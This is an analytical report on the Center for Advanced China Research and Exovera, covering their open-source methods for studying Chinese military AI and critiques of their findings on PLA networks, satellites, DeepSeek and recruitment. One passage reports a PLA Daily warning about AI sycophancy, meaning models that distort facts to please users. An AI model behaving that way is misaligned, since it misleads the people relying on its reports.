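# The Center for Advanced China Research, Exovera and the open-source study of Chinese military AI

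## The two organisations and their staff

The Center for Advanced China Research (CACR) and Exovera are American organisations that have studied China by reading what Chinese institutions publish. CACR was a non-profit in Washington, D.C., that worked mainly on the politics of the Chinese Communist Party and closed in 2023. Exovera is a company in Vienna, Virginia, just outside Washington, that sells data, software and analysis to the US government and to businesses. Much of its China work concerns military and technical matters. This report covers them together because both worked from Chinese-language material that anyone may lawfully obtain, and both wrote for people in Washington who make policy toward China or advise on it.

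This work is usually called open-source research, a term unrelated to open-source software. It uses only legally available, unclassified material: newspapers, speeches, technical journals, company registers and procurement records, meaning published requests for bids and notices of contract awards. CACR specialised in what China-watchers call authoritative sources, which are texts that state the official line, such as a leader's speech or a *People's Daily* editorial, while Exovera uses a wider range of sources.

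The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and despite its name it includes a navy, an air force and a rocket force as well as an army. "Intelligentization" (智能化) is the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command and planning. Chinese military writers treat it as the stage of modernisation after mechanization, which meant engines and armour, and informatization, which meant sensors and networks. A Chinese text that uses the word may therefore be about an ambition rather than equipment that any unit owns.

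Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian firms, universities and technology for military ends, and the reverse. Exovera calls this "military-civilian fusion" and classifies the Blue Ocean Information Network, a state-backed maritime system that the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation developed, as part of it. Because of this policy, a study of Chinese military AI has to look beyond military publishers, since a university laboratory or a commercial supplier may be doing the relevant work.

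### The Center for Advanced China Research

David Gitter founded CACR and ran it throughout its life. He earned a master's degree in Asian studies from George Washington University in 2015. By then or soon after, he had worked for the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's policy office and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, according to *David Gitter*, his author page at The Diplomat, which published many of his early articles. His subjects were Chinese foreign policy and Asian security.

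Sources differ on when the centre was founded. *David Gitter*, his page at Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, lists him as president from 2016 to 2023, whereas Intellispect's *Center For Advanced China Research*, a profile built from tax filings, gives 2018 as the year of establishment. The centre probably became a registered charity in 2018. It was certainly at work before then, since its first quarterly report covers October 2017 to January 2018.

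On its website the Center for Advanced China Research called itself an "independent, non-partisan" organisation that did Chinese-language research on China's domestic politics, foreign affairs and security policy. It was a 501(c)(3), the American legal form for a tax-exempt charity. The website lists four directors:

- Joseph Fewsmith, a political scientist at Boston University
- Robert Sutter, who teaches international affairs at George Washington University
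- Drew Thompson, a visiting senior research fellow at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore
- Gitter himself

The outside directors worked for nothing or nearly so; the most that any of them received in a year was $1,500.

The centre published most of its work under the Party Watch Initiative, its programme for tracking the Communist Party through Party-controlled publications. The initiative produced weekly, quarterly and annual reports and occasional feature articles, and had its own panel of academic advisers, including Anne-Marie Brady of the University of Canterbury and Nadège Rolland of the National Bureau of Asian Research. The *Party Watch Weekly Report* reached subscribers on Monday mornings and had a section for each of the main Party bureaucracies (propaganda, discipline, personnel and foreign liaison).

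The early titles on the blog of the Center for Advanced China Research include pieces on Party loyalty, propaganda, Xi Jinping's hold on power, China's GDP figures, relations with Taiwan and maritime ambitions. The blog covered technology when the Party itself raised the subject. One article is about the PLA's political work in cyberspace, and a series of at least two parts, "Seeking a Panacea", is about the Party-state's plans for artificial intelligence. The second part treats AI as a political science topic and deals with how the Party hoped to use it to improve its performance and so strengthen its claim to rule.

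Although the centre was a charity, it earned most of its revenue from fees and contracts for the kind of work it was set up to do, not from gifts and grants. ProPublica's *Center For Advanced China Research*, which reproduces figures from the centre's tax returns, shows that this income, listed as "program services", made up more than half of revenue from the start and over four-fifths from 2020.

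| Year | Total revenue | Program services | Contributions | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $362,003 | $212,003 | $150,000 | $214,690 |
| 2019 | $397,171 | $247,171 | $150,000 | $147,174 |
| 2020 | $1,056,059 | $906,059 | $150,000 | $444,317 |
| 2021 | $1,159,349 | $1,009,349 | $150,000 | $726,849 |
| 2022 | $1,374,044 | $1,132,996 | $235,000 | $1,235,428 |
| 2023 | $594,990 | $581,545 (as "other income") | $3,240 | $0 |

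The contributions were exactly $150,000 a year for four years and look like a single recurring grant. Income from paid work more than tripled between 2019 and 2020 and kept growing. The published figures don't identify the customers, which is a significant gap because a research centre that earns a million dollars a year from contracts presumably does much work that never appears on its blog. Its contract work made CACR more like a company such as Exovera than its charitable status implies, though it was far smaller. It had three or four paid officers in any year. Besides Gitter, whose salary reached $165,000 in 2022, they were Julia Bowie and Sandy Lu in the early years and Connor Swank and Julie Huynh later.

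CACR closed in 2023. Its last known annual survey, the *Party Watch Annual Report 2022* (2023), came out that January, and its last known publication, *Weekly Report 5|16 4.21.23-4.28.23* (2023), was posted on 1 May. Neither the weekly report nor the centre's website, which still describes its work in the present tense, mentions a closure. However, Intellispect's copy of the centre's 2023 tax return lists $1.3 million in grants labelled a "termination distribution": $1.1 million to George Washington University and $100,000 each to the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank on Asian security, and the National Bureau of Asian Research. The centre ended the year with no assets or debts, and ProPublica notes that it is missing from the tax authority's latest list of exempt organisations.

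American law requires a charity that dissolves to pass on its remaining assets for charitable or public purposes, so the gifts themselves are routine. Most of the money went to George Washington University, where Gitter had studied and Sutter taught. The university says the centre gave it a $1 million endowment for contemporary China studies, which pays for an annual fellowship for language study in China and for more courses on post-1949 China. *$1 Million Gift Creates New Fellowship and Study Opportunities on Contemporary China* (2023), which announced the endowment that August on the university's news site, GW Today, presented Gitter himself as the donor, and the fund carries his name.

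There is no public record of why the centre closed. Lack of money is unlikely to be the reason, since 2022 was its best year. Gitter has since set up a consultancy, Erelas LLC, become a nonresident fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research and entered Princeton's doctoral programme. No successor has continued Party Watch under the centre's name. CACR's work therefore ends in spring 2023, but it is useful for studying how the Party talked about technology up to then.

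### Exovera and its research arm

Exovera, which is still in business, grew out of a much larger firm, SOS International (SOSi). SOSi is a private, family-owned defence contractor founded in 1989 and based in Reston, Virginia, whose other businesses include military logistics and network engineering. Exovera traces its beginnings to 2006, when SOSi started a media-monitoring programme under contract to US Strategic Command, which is responsible for America's nuclear forces. SOSi made the programme a separate, wholly owned subsidiary in 2012. In 2020 SOSi bought NorthStar Systems, a Danish maker of analytics software, and invested in AppTek, which develops speech recognition and machine translation. Exovera built both companies' tools into its products.

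In March 2022, SOSi hired Bob Sogegian, a former executive of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, to run its subsidiary Exovera. Three years later, GovCon Wire's *Exovera Names Jennifer Moffatt as Business Development VP* (2025) reported that he was still chief executive and that SOSi was still the sole owner.

Exovera is a private firm with a private parent and publishes no accounts comparable to CACR's tax returns, so its funding is visible only when a contract becomes public. The company still does media monitoring. It announced on Business Wire that it had a State Department contract of up to five years to follow Iraqi and regional media for the US embassy in Baghdad. It is not known how much of its revenue comes from China research.

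Exovera's main product is a subscription platform called exoINSIGHT. It collects open-source records in bulk, translates them and lets analysts search them. It also has AI tools for spotting early signs of a development or a link between two companies. The platform can run on networks without internet access, which the company calls "disconnected environments", and this is a selling point for intelligence and military customers. In May 2024 Exovera said that it was adding up to one million records a day.

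Two years later, when SOSi agreed to combine the platform with military reference data from the British publisher Janes, the total had passed five billion. In its announcement, Janes (2026) lists the contents as media, scientific and technical research, information on defence industries, corporate and procurement records, and biographical data, chiefly on China, Russia and Iran. Janes calls exoINSIGHT SOSi's platform and does not mention Exovera. SOSi may have begun to absorb the subsidiary, or it may only have changed the branding.

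Several of Exovera's free China articles open with a notice that some or all of the linked sources are available only to exoINSIGHT subscribers, along with an offer of a trial account. The articles are thus partly advertising. More importantly, an outside reader often needs the company's own product to check its reading of a Chinese document.

Exovera's analysts work in or alongside its research arm, the Center for Intelligence Research and Analysis (CIRA), whose name is easy to confuse with CACR's. CIRA began before its connection with Exovera, at Defense Group Inc., a contractor in Vienna, Virginia, under James Mulvenon, a specialist on the Chinese military and cyber warfare. According to his biography on the website of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, Mulvenon ran teams of nearly twenty linguist-analysts with security clearances, who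 did open-source research for the US government in Chinese, Russian, Arabic and other languages.

SOSi bought Defense Group in September 2017 on undisclosed terms (Washington Technology, *SOSi adds Defense Group Inc. in second intelligence market buy*, 2017). Four years later it announced CIRA as a new centre. Leishman (2021), in *SOSi Opens Center for Intelligence Research and Analysis*, described how the analysts used Exovera's software and told its engineers what needed fixing. The centre's name, director and line of work all match the old Defense Group operation, so the opening looks like a relaunch. CIRA then belonged directly to SOSi, but by early 2024 it was being presented as Exovera's, notably on a study of Chinese censorship for the same congressional commission.

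CIRA is the research department of Exovera, a government contractor, though it now calls itself a "national security think tank". In the same description, Exovera says the centre serves the US government and Fortune 500 companies, and offers them research and "operational capabilities" that include dark-web monitoring and forensic investigations. This does not make CIRA's findings wrong, and hard questions from paying customers may well sharpen them, but a firm that sells intelligence on China has a commercial interest in China seeming important enough to pay to learn about. The public reports are probably a small share of what CIRA's analysts write.

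Several people who work on China can be named, but some of their positions are unclear. Jonathan Ray joined as Director of Open Source in November 2023. Kieran Green was Chief China Analyst by February 2024, when Exovera publicised his conversation with *The Washington Post* about the censorship study. Kenneth W. Allen and Brian Lafferty wrote a report on how the PLA's air force presents itself to foreigners, for which they reviewed all the articles about the air force that the *China Military Online* website published from 2018 to 2023. Exovera's notice gives neither man a job title, so they may be employees or outside contributors. Jennifer Chang signs articles as a China research analyst.

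The group's output is more specialised than CACR's was. In the first half of 2025, Exovera issued monthly tallies of what the PLA's services had published, a report on possible Chinese help for a sanctioned Russian chipmaker, and a series on Western-trained mathematicians who work with Chinese institutions or companies.

Exovera has recruited senior advisers and salespeople from American intelligence. Robert J. Giesler, whom it describes as a senior retired member of the US intelligence community, became a strategic adviser in August 2023, covering technology, data and business strategy. Jennifer Moffatt became vice president for business development in June 2025. She came from the CIA, where, according to Exovera (2025), she had been chief of strategic partnerships at the Open Source Enterprise, the agency's unit for collecting and analysing public information. Both appointments are at least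 as relevant to government sales as to research, and neither is much of a guide to the quality of the company's China analysis. OpenSanctions' *Exovera* lists the company among those under Chinese sanctions.

No known source documents shared staff, a contract, a merger or a common name between CACR and Exovera. Their closest known link was a conference on the Communist Party's centenary that CIRA and CSIS held in November 2021. According to SOSi (2021), the speakers included Fewsmith, then a CACR director, and Alice Miller, a former director, both appearing under their university affiliations.

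## How analysts read Chinese-language sources

In autumn 2022 CACR and George Washington University's East Asia National Resource Center ran ten free evening classes to teach CACR's methods to American students and young professionals who already read Chinese well. According to CACR's *China Open Source Research Course*, no earlier national security course had dealt specifically with using open sources to analyse Chinese policy. Each class paired a lecture with a group exercise, such as drawing conclusions from an issue of the *People's Daily*. CACR advertised a second round for autumn 2023 but closed that year.

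The syllabus covered official documents, PLA materials, trade data, company records, social media and satellite images. It had no separate class on procurement records, patents or scientific papers, although people who study Chinese military technology now rely on them heavily. These sources are useful for different questions. A speech is good evidence of what a leader wants people to believe but poor evidence of what an army can do. A satellite photograph shows where an object was on a certain day, but not why it was there.

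### Speeches, newspapers and military textbooks

Joseph Fewsmith, one of CACR's directors, taught the class on authoritative documents. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst who had also been a CACR director, devised a common way of ranking them. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains her rule that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. An editorial in the *People's Daily* ranks high because it represents the newspaper, and through it the Party's Central Committee. An article in the same paper under a scholar's name ranks much lower. Foreign journalists like to quote the *Global Times* because it is quick and belligerent. It belongs to the *People's Daily*, but its commentary does not represent that paper's views. The commentary can still be a sign of public pressure that the government has chosen to allow.

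Some sources are hard to rank by authority, and experts revise their judgments about them. The *People's Daily* prints foreign policy commentaries under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, first classed these as "quasi-authoritative" and later moved them down to the upper end of the non-authoritative group.

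A source's rank matters most in a crisis. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, studied the warnings China gave before it used force in Korea, against India and the Soviet Union, and in Vietnam. As each dispute went on, the warnings came from higher levels of authority and the threats became more explicit. A reader who gave every angry editorial equal weight would miss this escalation. But China also issued graded warnings in disputes where it then held back, as over Taiwan in 1991, so such warnings show that China might use force but don't establish that it will.

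Peter Mattis taught the class on the PLA. His earlier *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (Mattis, 2015) suggests a quick way to judge an analyst's credibility, which is to see which Chinese book on strategy he or she cites. *Unrestricted Warfare*, which is famous abroad, gives the personal views of two colonels. *The Science of Military Strategy* was written by 35 researchers at the Academy of Military Science and cleared with the relevant PLA departments, so it is much better evidence of how the PLA has decided to fight a war, though not of whether it could fight that way.

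Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, found that a set phrase changed in the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. That edition makes "intelligentized" warfare the main form of future conflict, whereas earlier PLA thinking had centred on "informatized" warfare. Some of the change may reflect different authors, because the 2020 edition comes from China's National Defense University and the 2013 edition that Mattis recommended comes from the Academy.

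### A worked reading: AI and the commander

Analysts usually ask who is speaking in an authoritative text, at what rank, whether a set phrase has changed and who else repeats it. Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, applied much of this method to *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' own newspaper. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), an article on the website War on the Rocks, Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for statements about AI and command.

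*PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, and it prints nothing without authorisation. It is therefore strong evidence of the Commission's public position, but Lim does not treat it as evidence of what officers think in private.

Articles vary in authority. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, gives the background of two men who wrote in PLA Daily about artificial general intelligence. Both were at the National Defense University, and one of them, Hu Xiaofeng, had been a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. His views deserve more attention than an unknown lieutenant's, but by Miller's rule a signed essay still ranks below an editorial. Lim's keyword search ignored these differences and counted any article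 that contained the right phrases.

These phrases leave the final decision to a human, for example "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Lim found 45 articles of this kind in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Over the same period, articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems grew from 967 to 2,513, and those that link AI to command roughly tripled, so most of the increase comes from the paper writing more about AI. It is more telling that the paper's position stayed the same. A writer in 2018 called humans the "leading factor" in war, and a writer in 2025 argued that only a human commander can bear war's risks and responsibility. Analysts would have noticed if the paper had dropped this formula. Keeping it through seven years of growing enthusiasm for AI is less noticeable, but it does suggest a settled position.

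The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) describes a New Year's Eve article in *PLA Daily* that makes a similar argument. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* covers another, about models that distort facts to please their users. Both articles come from the same newspaper, so they add repetition more than authority. Chinese defence leaders' public commitment to human control of weapons, which Reuters noted in October 2025, carries more weight.

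Lim also looked at what the paper leaves out. It often discusses poor training data, in 77 articles in 2025 compared with nine in 2018, and it increasingly mentions fabricated data. No article connects either problem with Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, which gives frightened subordinates a reason to send false reports that AI systems may then learn from. The military may not have seen the connection, or printing it may not be allowed, and Lim concedes that open sources cannot settle which. His larger suggestion is that Xi hopes AI will make up for the commanders he has removed. The newspaper counts don't establish this, and Lim draws on other evidence for it, including Georgetown University researchers' work on procurement requests.

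### What article counts measure

Exovera and its associates also count articles, and simple counts are easy to misread. For *What the PLA Air Force Says About Itself* (2023), Allen and Lafferty reviewed 169 English-language articles from *China Military Online* and learned a fair amount about the air force's aims and equipment. A deputy commander announced in 2018 that China would have a "world-class" air force by mid-century, and Xi endorsed the goal a year later, which gave it more authority. Thirty articles reported that the air force had done something for the first time. But the website had nothing on how the force is organised or on its four best-known training competitions and exercises.

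The number of articles fell by about two-thirds, from 62 in 2018 to 20 in 2022, even though, according to the articles, Chinese fighters and bombers were flying over the sea more often during that period.

Exovera's monthly tallies, which start with January 2025, cover official websites in Chinese and English. Two of the reports contradict each other. The first key finding in Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in April 2025* (2025) is that the Navy had passed the Army for the first time, probably because of the Navy's 76th anniversary. Exovera repeated this in its web summary. Yet Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025) has the Army ahead in every month from January to June, and Exovera presented the Navy's lead in July as a break with the past. The reports' own tables give these figures:

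| Month (2025) | Total | Army | Navy | Different figures elsewhere in the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 188 | 69 | 68 | June report: total 190, Army 67, Navy 72 |
| May | 165 | 79 | 41 | Second table in the May report: total 174, Army 86 |
| June | 162 | 68 | 51 | July report: total 157, Army 54 |
| July | 147 | 48 | 61 | |

The April report's figures put the Army ahead by one article, so its finding that the Navy led is wrong and the July statement is right. Exovera left out several articles about the Navy's anniversary because it found nothing of value in them. Counting them would have put the Navy ahead, which probably explains the error. The June report put the Navy five articles ahead for April, but Exovera returned to the original figures a month later.

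July's result is firmer, but Exovera's explanation for it is incomplete. Exovera credits the Navy's lead mainly to the aircraft carrier *Shandong*'s five-day visit to Hong Kong, which produced ten articles, several of them only a few photographs or a short video. Without those ten, the Navy would still have led by 51 to 48, because coverage of the Army had dropped by 20 articles since June. That drop does not show that the Army trained less in July, since a month of hard training at a remote base may produce no articles. The series is also an incomplete measure of publicity, because Exovera excluded *PLA Daily* from the start.

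Exovera has sometimes made the mistake of treating the number of articles as a measure of PLA activity. Its summary for March described a larger number of articles as an "increase in activity". Its monthly reports also treat the small number of articles on joint training, in which two or more services train together, as a sign that the PLA does little of it. That may well be true, but the small number of articles is weak evidence for it, because from April to July Exovera also found no articles on the training of new conscripts, which the PLA certainly carries out.

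### Tenders, patents, company records and satellite images

A procurement record comes closer to what the military does, because a buyer has to tell suppliers what it wants. The record can identify the buyer and date the need, and an award notice can identify the supplier. Neither shows that the supplier delivered or that the product works. Reuters reviewed hundreds of procurement records, patents and research papers for its October 2025 report on Chinese military AI. A dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and only one referred to Alibaba's rival model, Qwen. Reuters said it could not establish whether all the products in the documents had been built, or verify every tender in a parallel study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Exovera is similarly cautious, calling one of its own articles on PLA procurement a "preliminary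 exploration".

Patents and papers show what researchers are working on and with what tools. Over two years, Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that cited Nvidia's A100 chip, which Washington had banned from export to China in 2022, and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. The documents don't record when the Nvidia chips left the United States, so they cannot show whether anyone broke the ban. Claims about performance need even more care. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this, and human planners seem unlikely to work through 10,000 scenarios at all.

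Company records list owners, directors and registered addresses, which help analysts trace military-civil fusion. Exovera used this approach on USpace, a Hong Kong electronics company that had no background in aerospace before it became important in satellite manufacturing. Company records can show who owns such a firm, but Exovera's claim that USpace is quietly serving China's strategic ambitions is an interpretation. Exovera claimed only "potential links" to the drug trade for a Chinese chemical supplier with state origins and a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands.

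Satellite images are the only source here that does not depend on what Chinese institutions choose to write down. On 29 November 2023, a commercial satellite photographed six J-20 stealth fighters in the open at Wuyishan Airbase in south-eastern China. Analysts at the US Air Force's Air University wrote in April 2024 that the brigade there "appeared" to be converting to the J-20, which is a reasonable inference from the aircraft observed. Images are of limited use for studying AI, though, because a drone that chooses its own targets may look the same from above as one controlled by a pilot on the ground.

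### The main objections

Sceptics object that most of this material is propaganda. Mattis, discussing China's defence white papers, argues that "useful propaganda must contain truth", since officials and soldiers have to learn the current policy from somewhere. He would still not use a white paper to judge what the PLA can do.

Kenneth Allen, who compiled the articles behind Exovera's monthly counts, has a more practical suggestion, which is to search for reports of failure. *China's Army in 2025* (2026), an AI-assisted guide that Allen checked, introduces his collection of 186 English and 600 Chinese articles from that year. He advises researchers to look for the words "issue" and "problem", which occur 194 and 300 times respectively. One article describes an engineer company that started with "no equipment and no technical backbone". Another describes radar operators losing their targets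 under jamming. Chinese-language articles are more useful for this kind of search because much of the English material is meant to impress foreigners. *China's Navy in 2025* (2026), the companion guide, draws the same contrast between Chinese and English articles about the navy.

The admissions in these articles are a good reason not to dismiss propaganda as worthless, but they are also selected. Most of the articles follow a fixed plot in which a unit finds a problem, its leaders or Party committee step in and performance improves. This plot requires a problem, whether or not the problem is common. The Army guide advises giving more weight to a failing that recurs in unrelated units and treating silence as no evidence. By that standard, Exovera's most useful monthly finding may be that small units keep reporting trouble with staff turnover.

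Access is also shrinking. Foreigners could subscribe to the Chinese air force's newspaper from 2009 until the authorities restricted foreign subscriptions in 2018. PLA articles used to identify units by five-digit cover numbers, but Exovera found none in the 2025 articles. Censors now edit tail numbers out of aircraft photographs, though they miss some. One picture in April showed a transport plane's number, which Exovera traced to a division in Wuhan. The US government also stopped sharing its translations of Chinese documents with the public, which the University of Southern Denmark lists as a serious loss for researchers who don't read Chinese.

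CACR replied that open sources matter more as China becomes more closed, and that satellite images and social media partly replace the sources that have been lost. That argument is stronger for ships and airfields than for debates among officers. Analysts could also share more of their material. Mattis urged them to explain which sources they chose and why, but Exovera withheld its source list for May and told readers to ask for it. Allen partly fixed this by releasing the full articles in 2026.

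For military AI, the most serious risk is mistaking a plan for a capability. The Navy guide advises checking one kind of source against another, as can be done with robot dogs. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in a group and clear explosives. Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them. Six months later Exovera logged a 22-second official video of a robot dog on a border patrol. The machine runs along a fence, with six riflemen behind it and another soldier holding the controls. This falls well short of what the tender asked for, though the video is publicity too, and better machines may exist elsewhere.

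## What the analyses say about Chinese technology and military AI

CACR seldom had to distinguish military plans from capabilities, because it wrote mainly about how the Party intended to rule. Party Watch described its annual report as a forward-looking estimate of trends in the regime, drawn from the year's monitoring and from outside scholars. *Party Watch Annual Report 2018* (Gitter, Heath and colleagues, 2018) covers the year to October 2018 in six chapters. Five are about Xi's concentration of power, a new supervisory commission with authority over almost every public official, propaganda abroad, efforts to co-opt foreign elites and overseas Chinese, and the Party's contacts with foreign political parties.

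The sixth, by Samantha Hoffman, is about what the Party calls "source governance", which means using surveillance, big data and cloud computing to find problems, including troublesome individuals, and deal with them before they spread. Hoffman traced the idea to the 1980s and found that it covered corruption, the economy and public services as well as unrest. She doubted that it would work as well as the Party hoped, because better technology does not fix corruption or create the rule of law.

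AI was a small part of CACR's known work. Hoffman's chapter is related to AI and the "Seeking a Panacea" series deals with it directly, but both concern government. Exovera is a much more useful source than CACR on AI in weapons and command.

### Networks, satellites and deception

Exovera's *The PLA’s Use of Multi-Domain Mesh Networks* (2025), the most directly military of the AI studies, examines how far the PLA has progressed in linking its forces for "multi-domain precision warfare". Under this doctrine, ships, aircraft, satellites and ground units share what they detect, AI picks out the important targets, and the best-placed weapon fires, whichever service owns it. In a mesh network, each member can relay data for the others, so data can still get through if the enemy destroys one of them. The United States has a similar project, Joint All-Domain Command and Control.

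Exovera concluded that the PLA has moved toward this kind of fusion, though important parts remain unfinished. Its best example of progress comes from a June 2025 interview on the state broadcaster CCTV, in which an unnamed defence expert said that a Type 055 destroyer and a KJ-600 early-warning aircraft had shared targets in real time. Exovera reports this as a claim, but then states as fact that such links let aircraft and drones work with a hypersonic missile to hit targets 1,500 kilometres away. An unnamed television guest's statement is weak evidence for that. The example also concerns data links, which can pass a target from an aircraft to a ship without AI.

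Most of the AI in the report runs on satellites. In May 2025 China launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which is planned to have 2,800 satellites and 100 computing centres on the ground. The satellites process data on board, so they don't have to send all of it to the ground before it can be used. Exovera expects the constellation to advance the PLA's networks. That is reasonable given military-civil fusion, but Exovera describes the project as commercial and names no military customer. It also gives the constellation the Chinese name of a different project, the Space-Air-Ground-Sea Integrated Network, which would mislead anyone searching Chinese records for it. That network is still in development, and its designers have trouble allocating bandwidth and computing power and keeping connections reliable.

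The PLA's yearly purchases of fibre-optic cable reached 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) in 2024. Fibre is hard to jam or tap and could carry large amounts of data between command centres. Exovera doesn't establish how much of the cable went into networks linking these centres. It says fibre is not yet common in them, but its evidence is an article on Zhihu, a website best known for questions and answers from the public.

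A network of this kind needs sensors that can follow moving objects, and Exovera found that China has made modest progress on them. According to Exovera's *China's Space-Based Moving Target Indication (MTI) Capabilities* (2025), the Jilin-1 satellites have had a limited ability to detect aircraft since 2018, and in 2024 China launched its first satellite dedicated to tracking objects at sea. AI image recognition is one of several techniques that Chinese researchers are still developing.

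Exovera's *China Developing New Methods to Counter Overhead ISR Systems* (2025) turns to the opposite problem, which is how China might fool other countries' intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) satellites and aircraft. The sources are recent papers from Chinese institutions, and Exovera picks out three techniques:

- Inserting false targets into the images of synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture by combining echoes collected along a flight path
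- Covering an object with surfaces that change how they reflect radar, to hide it or make it seem to be elsewhere
- Using a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one learns to make fakes that the other cannot detect, to produce more convincing false signals

Only the last of the three inherently involves AI, although Exovera presents them together as a shift toward "adaptive, AI-driven deception tools". It does say that all three are under development. A handful of papers is weak evidence for a tool that can mislead a foreign satellite in real time, because a network that has learned to fool one detector in a laboratory may fail against a radar whose processing the network's developers have never seen.

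The Star's *'New form of war'* (2026) describes a paper from that April in which the engineer Li Fukai and colleagues at leading state defence institutes argued that AI could make radar and communications faster and harder to disrupt. They have good access to military programmes, but they were also making the case for their own field.

### Company ties and a university in Abu Dhabi

Exovera has also studied Chinese AI by tracing who owns, employs or funds whom. At the end of January 2025 it profiled DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose models later appeared in PLA tenders. The profile, *DeepSeek* (2025), relies on Chinese company registers, DeepSeek's own technical report and press accounts. The register lists two shareholders: the founder, Liang Wenfeng, with 1 per cent, and a partnership with 99 per cent. Liang owns 50.1 per cent of the partnership, which gives him at least 50.6 per cent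 of DeepSeek before any indirect holdings. Exovera also traced the links between DeepSeek and High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade.

The profile is less reliable on staff and costs. Exovera counts 139 research staff, while the register lists only four people in the company's social insurance scheme. The others may work for affiliates, or the entry may be out of date. Exovera also repeats DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for training its V3 model. That figure covers only 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and leaves out salaries and earlier experiments.

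In any case, a company's ownership records reveal little about military use of its technology. That February the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. It ran on DeepSeek, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025).

Exovera's *MBZUAI University Ties to China and Russia* (2025) applies a similar method to people. It examines whether China and Russia could gain American technology through the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate AI university in Abu Dhabi. The evidence consists of appointments, joint laboratories, start-ups and research partnerships. Exovera reports that the university's president, Eric Xing, has academic and business connections in China, and that two of its faculty, Ivan Laptev and Maxim Panov, have long-standing affiliations with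 Russian firms that Exovera calls defence-related.

Because of these affiliations, Exovera was concerned that the United Arab Emirates might become a "pass through" point between American researchers and sanctioned or hostile organisations. Such affiliations are a reason to look for a technology transfer, but they are not evidence of one. To establish a transfer, an analyst would have to identify what was transferred and who received it. Exovera presents its conclusion as a risk for policymakers to consider, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

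The Jamestown Foundation's *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists* is more specific, pointing to China-funded joint research on subjects with military applications and to the university's access to Nvidia's export-controlled A100 chips. But Jamestown called it only "plausible" that the chips were helping research useful to the PLA.

Xing disputes this line of argument. In August 2024, ten months before Exovera's report, he responded to a Jamestown article by writing to Peter Mattis, who had taught CACR's class on the PLA. In *Letter to Peter Mattis*, Xing (2024) said that the article's claims about the university's leaders rested on "tenuous connections", and he objected to its use of a Chinese honour he had received in 2017. His position gives him an obvious interest, but his point about connections is a fair objection to any case that rests mainly on biographies.

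### Two mathematicians

Two Exovera articles from May 2025 rely on a longer chain of inference than the rest of its AI work. *Western Trained Topologists Serving China* opens with the claim that China is recruiting topologists to spur AI development and overtake the West. The first article profiles Ma Xiaonan, who left Paris for Nankai University in November 2024. The second is about Laurent Lafforgue, a French mathematician who joined the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2021.

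Topology is the study of the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces and the number of holes. Its most direct use in machine learning is topological data analysis. The analyst treats each item in a dataset as a point and grows a ball around every point at the same rate. If the points lie roughly on a ring, the balls first merge into scattered clumps, then form a loop with a hole in the middle, and finally fill the hole. The analyst records the radius at which each clump or hole appears and the radius at which it vanishes. Features that last over a wide range of radii probably reflect real structure in the data, and brief ones are probably noise. A learning system can take these records as inputs, which is useful where shape matters, as with proteins.

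Exovera goes further and says that topology can advance large language models. But these models rest mainly on linear algebra, calculus and probability, while topological data analysis is a more specialized tool. Exovera supports its claim by suggesting that topology may "perhaps" lead to algorithms as adaptable as natural systems. It also says that better protein prediction could help someone design a biological weapon, which may be true but has no particular connection with Ma.

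Ma's move and his standing as a mathematician are not in doubt. His research, however, is a long way from data analysis. Much of it concerns the Atiyah–Singer index theorem, which is about a class of differential operators called elliptic. The index of such an operator *D* is

index(*D*) = dim ker *D* − dim coker *D*

or the number of independent solutions of *Df* = 0 minus the number of independent conditions that *g* must meet before *Df* = *g* can be solved. The theorem gives this number in terms of topology, without anyone having to solve the equation. It is among the great results of twentieth-century mathematics, but it is not a method for finding patterns in data. The papers by Ma that Exovera names, on Bergman kernels and on a quantity called the η-invariant, are pure mathematics too, and none is about AI.

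Exovera also doesn't quote anyone at Nankai or in the Chinese government saying that Ma was hired for AI. It found that his new institute receives money from the education ministry and the national science fund, which it admits is common for civilian research. Its evidence of a defence connection is an April 2023 article that mentions the institute's contributions to national defence without details. The article is mainly about a meeting on cooperation with two universities that have PLA ties. It appeared 19 months before Ma took up his post, so it concerns his employer rather than his work.

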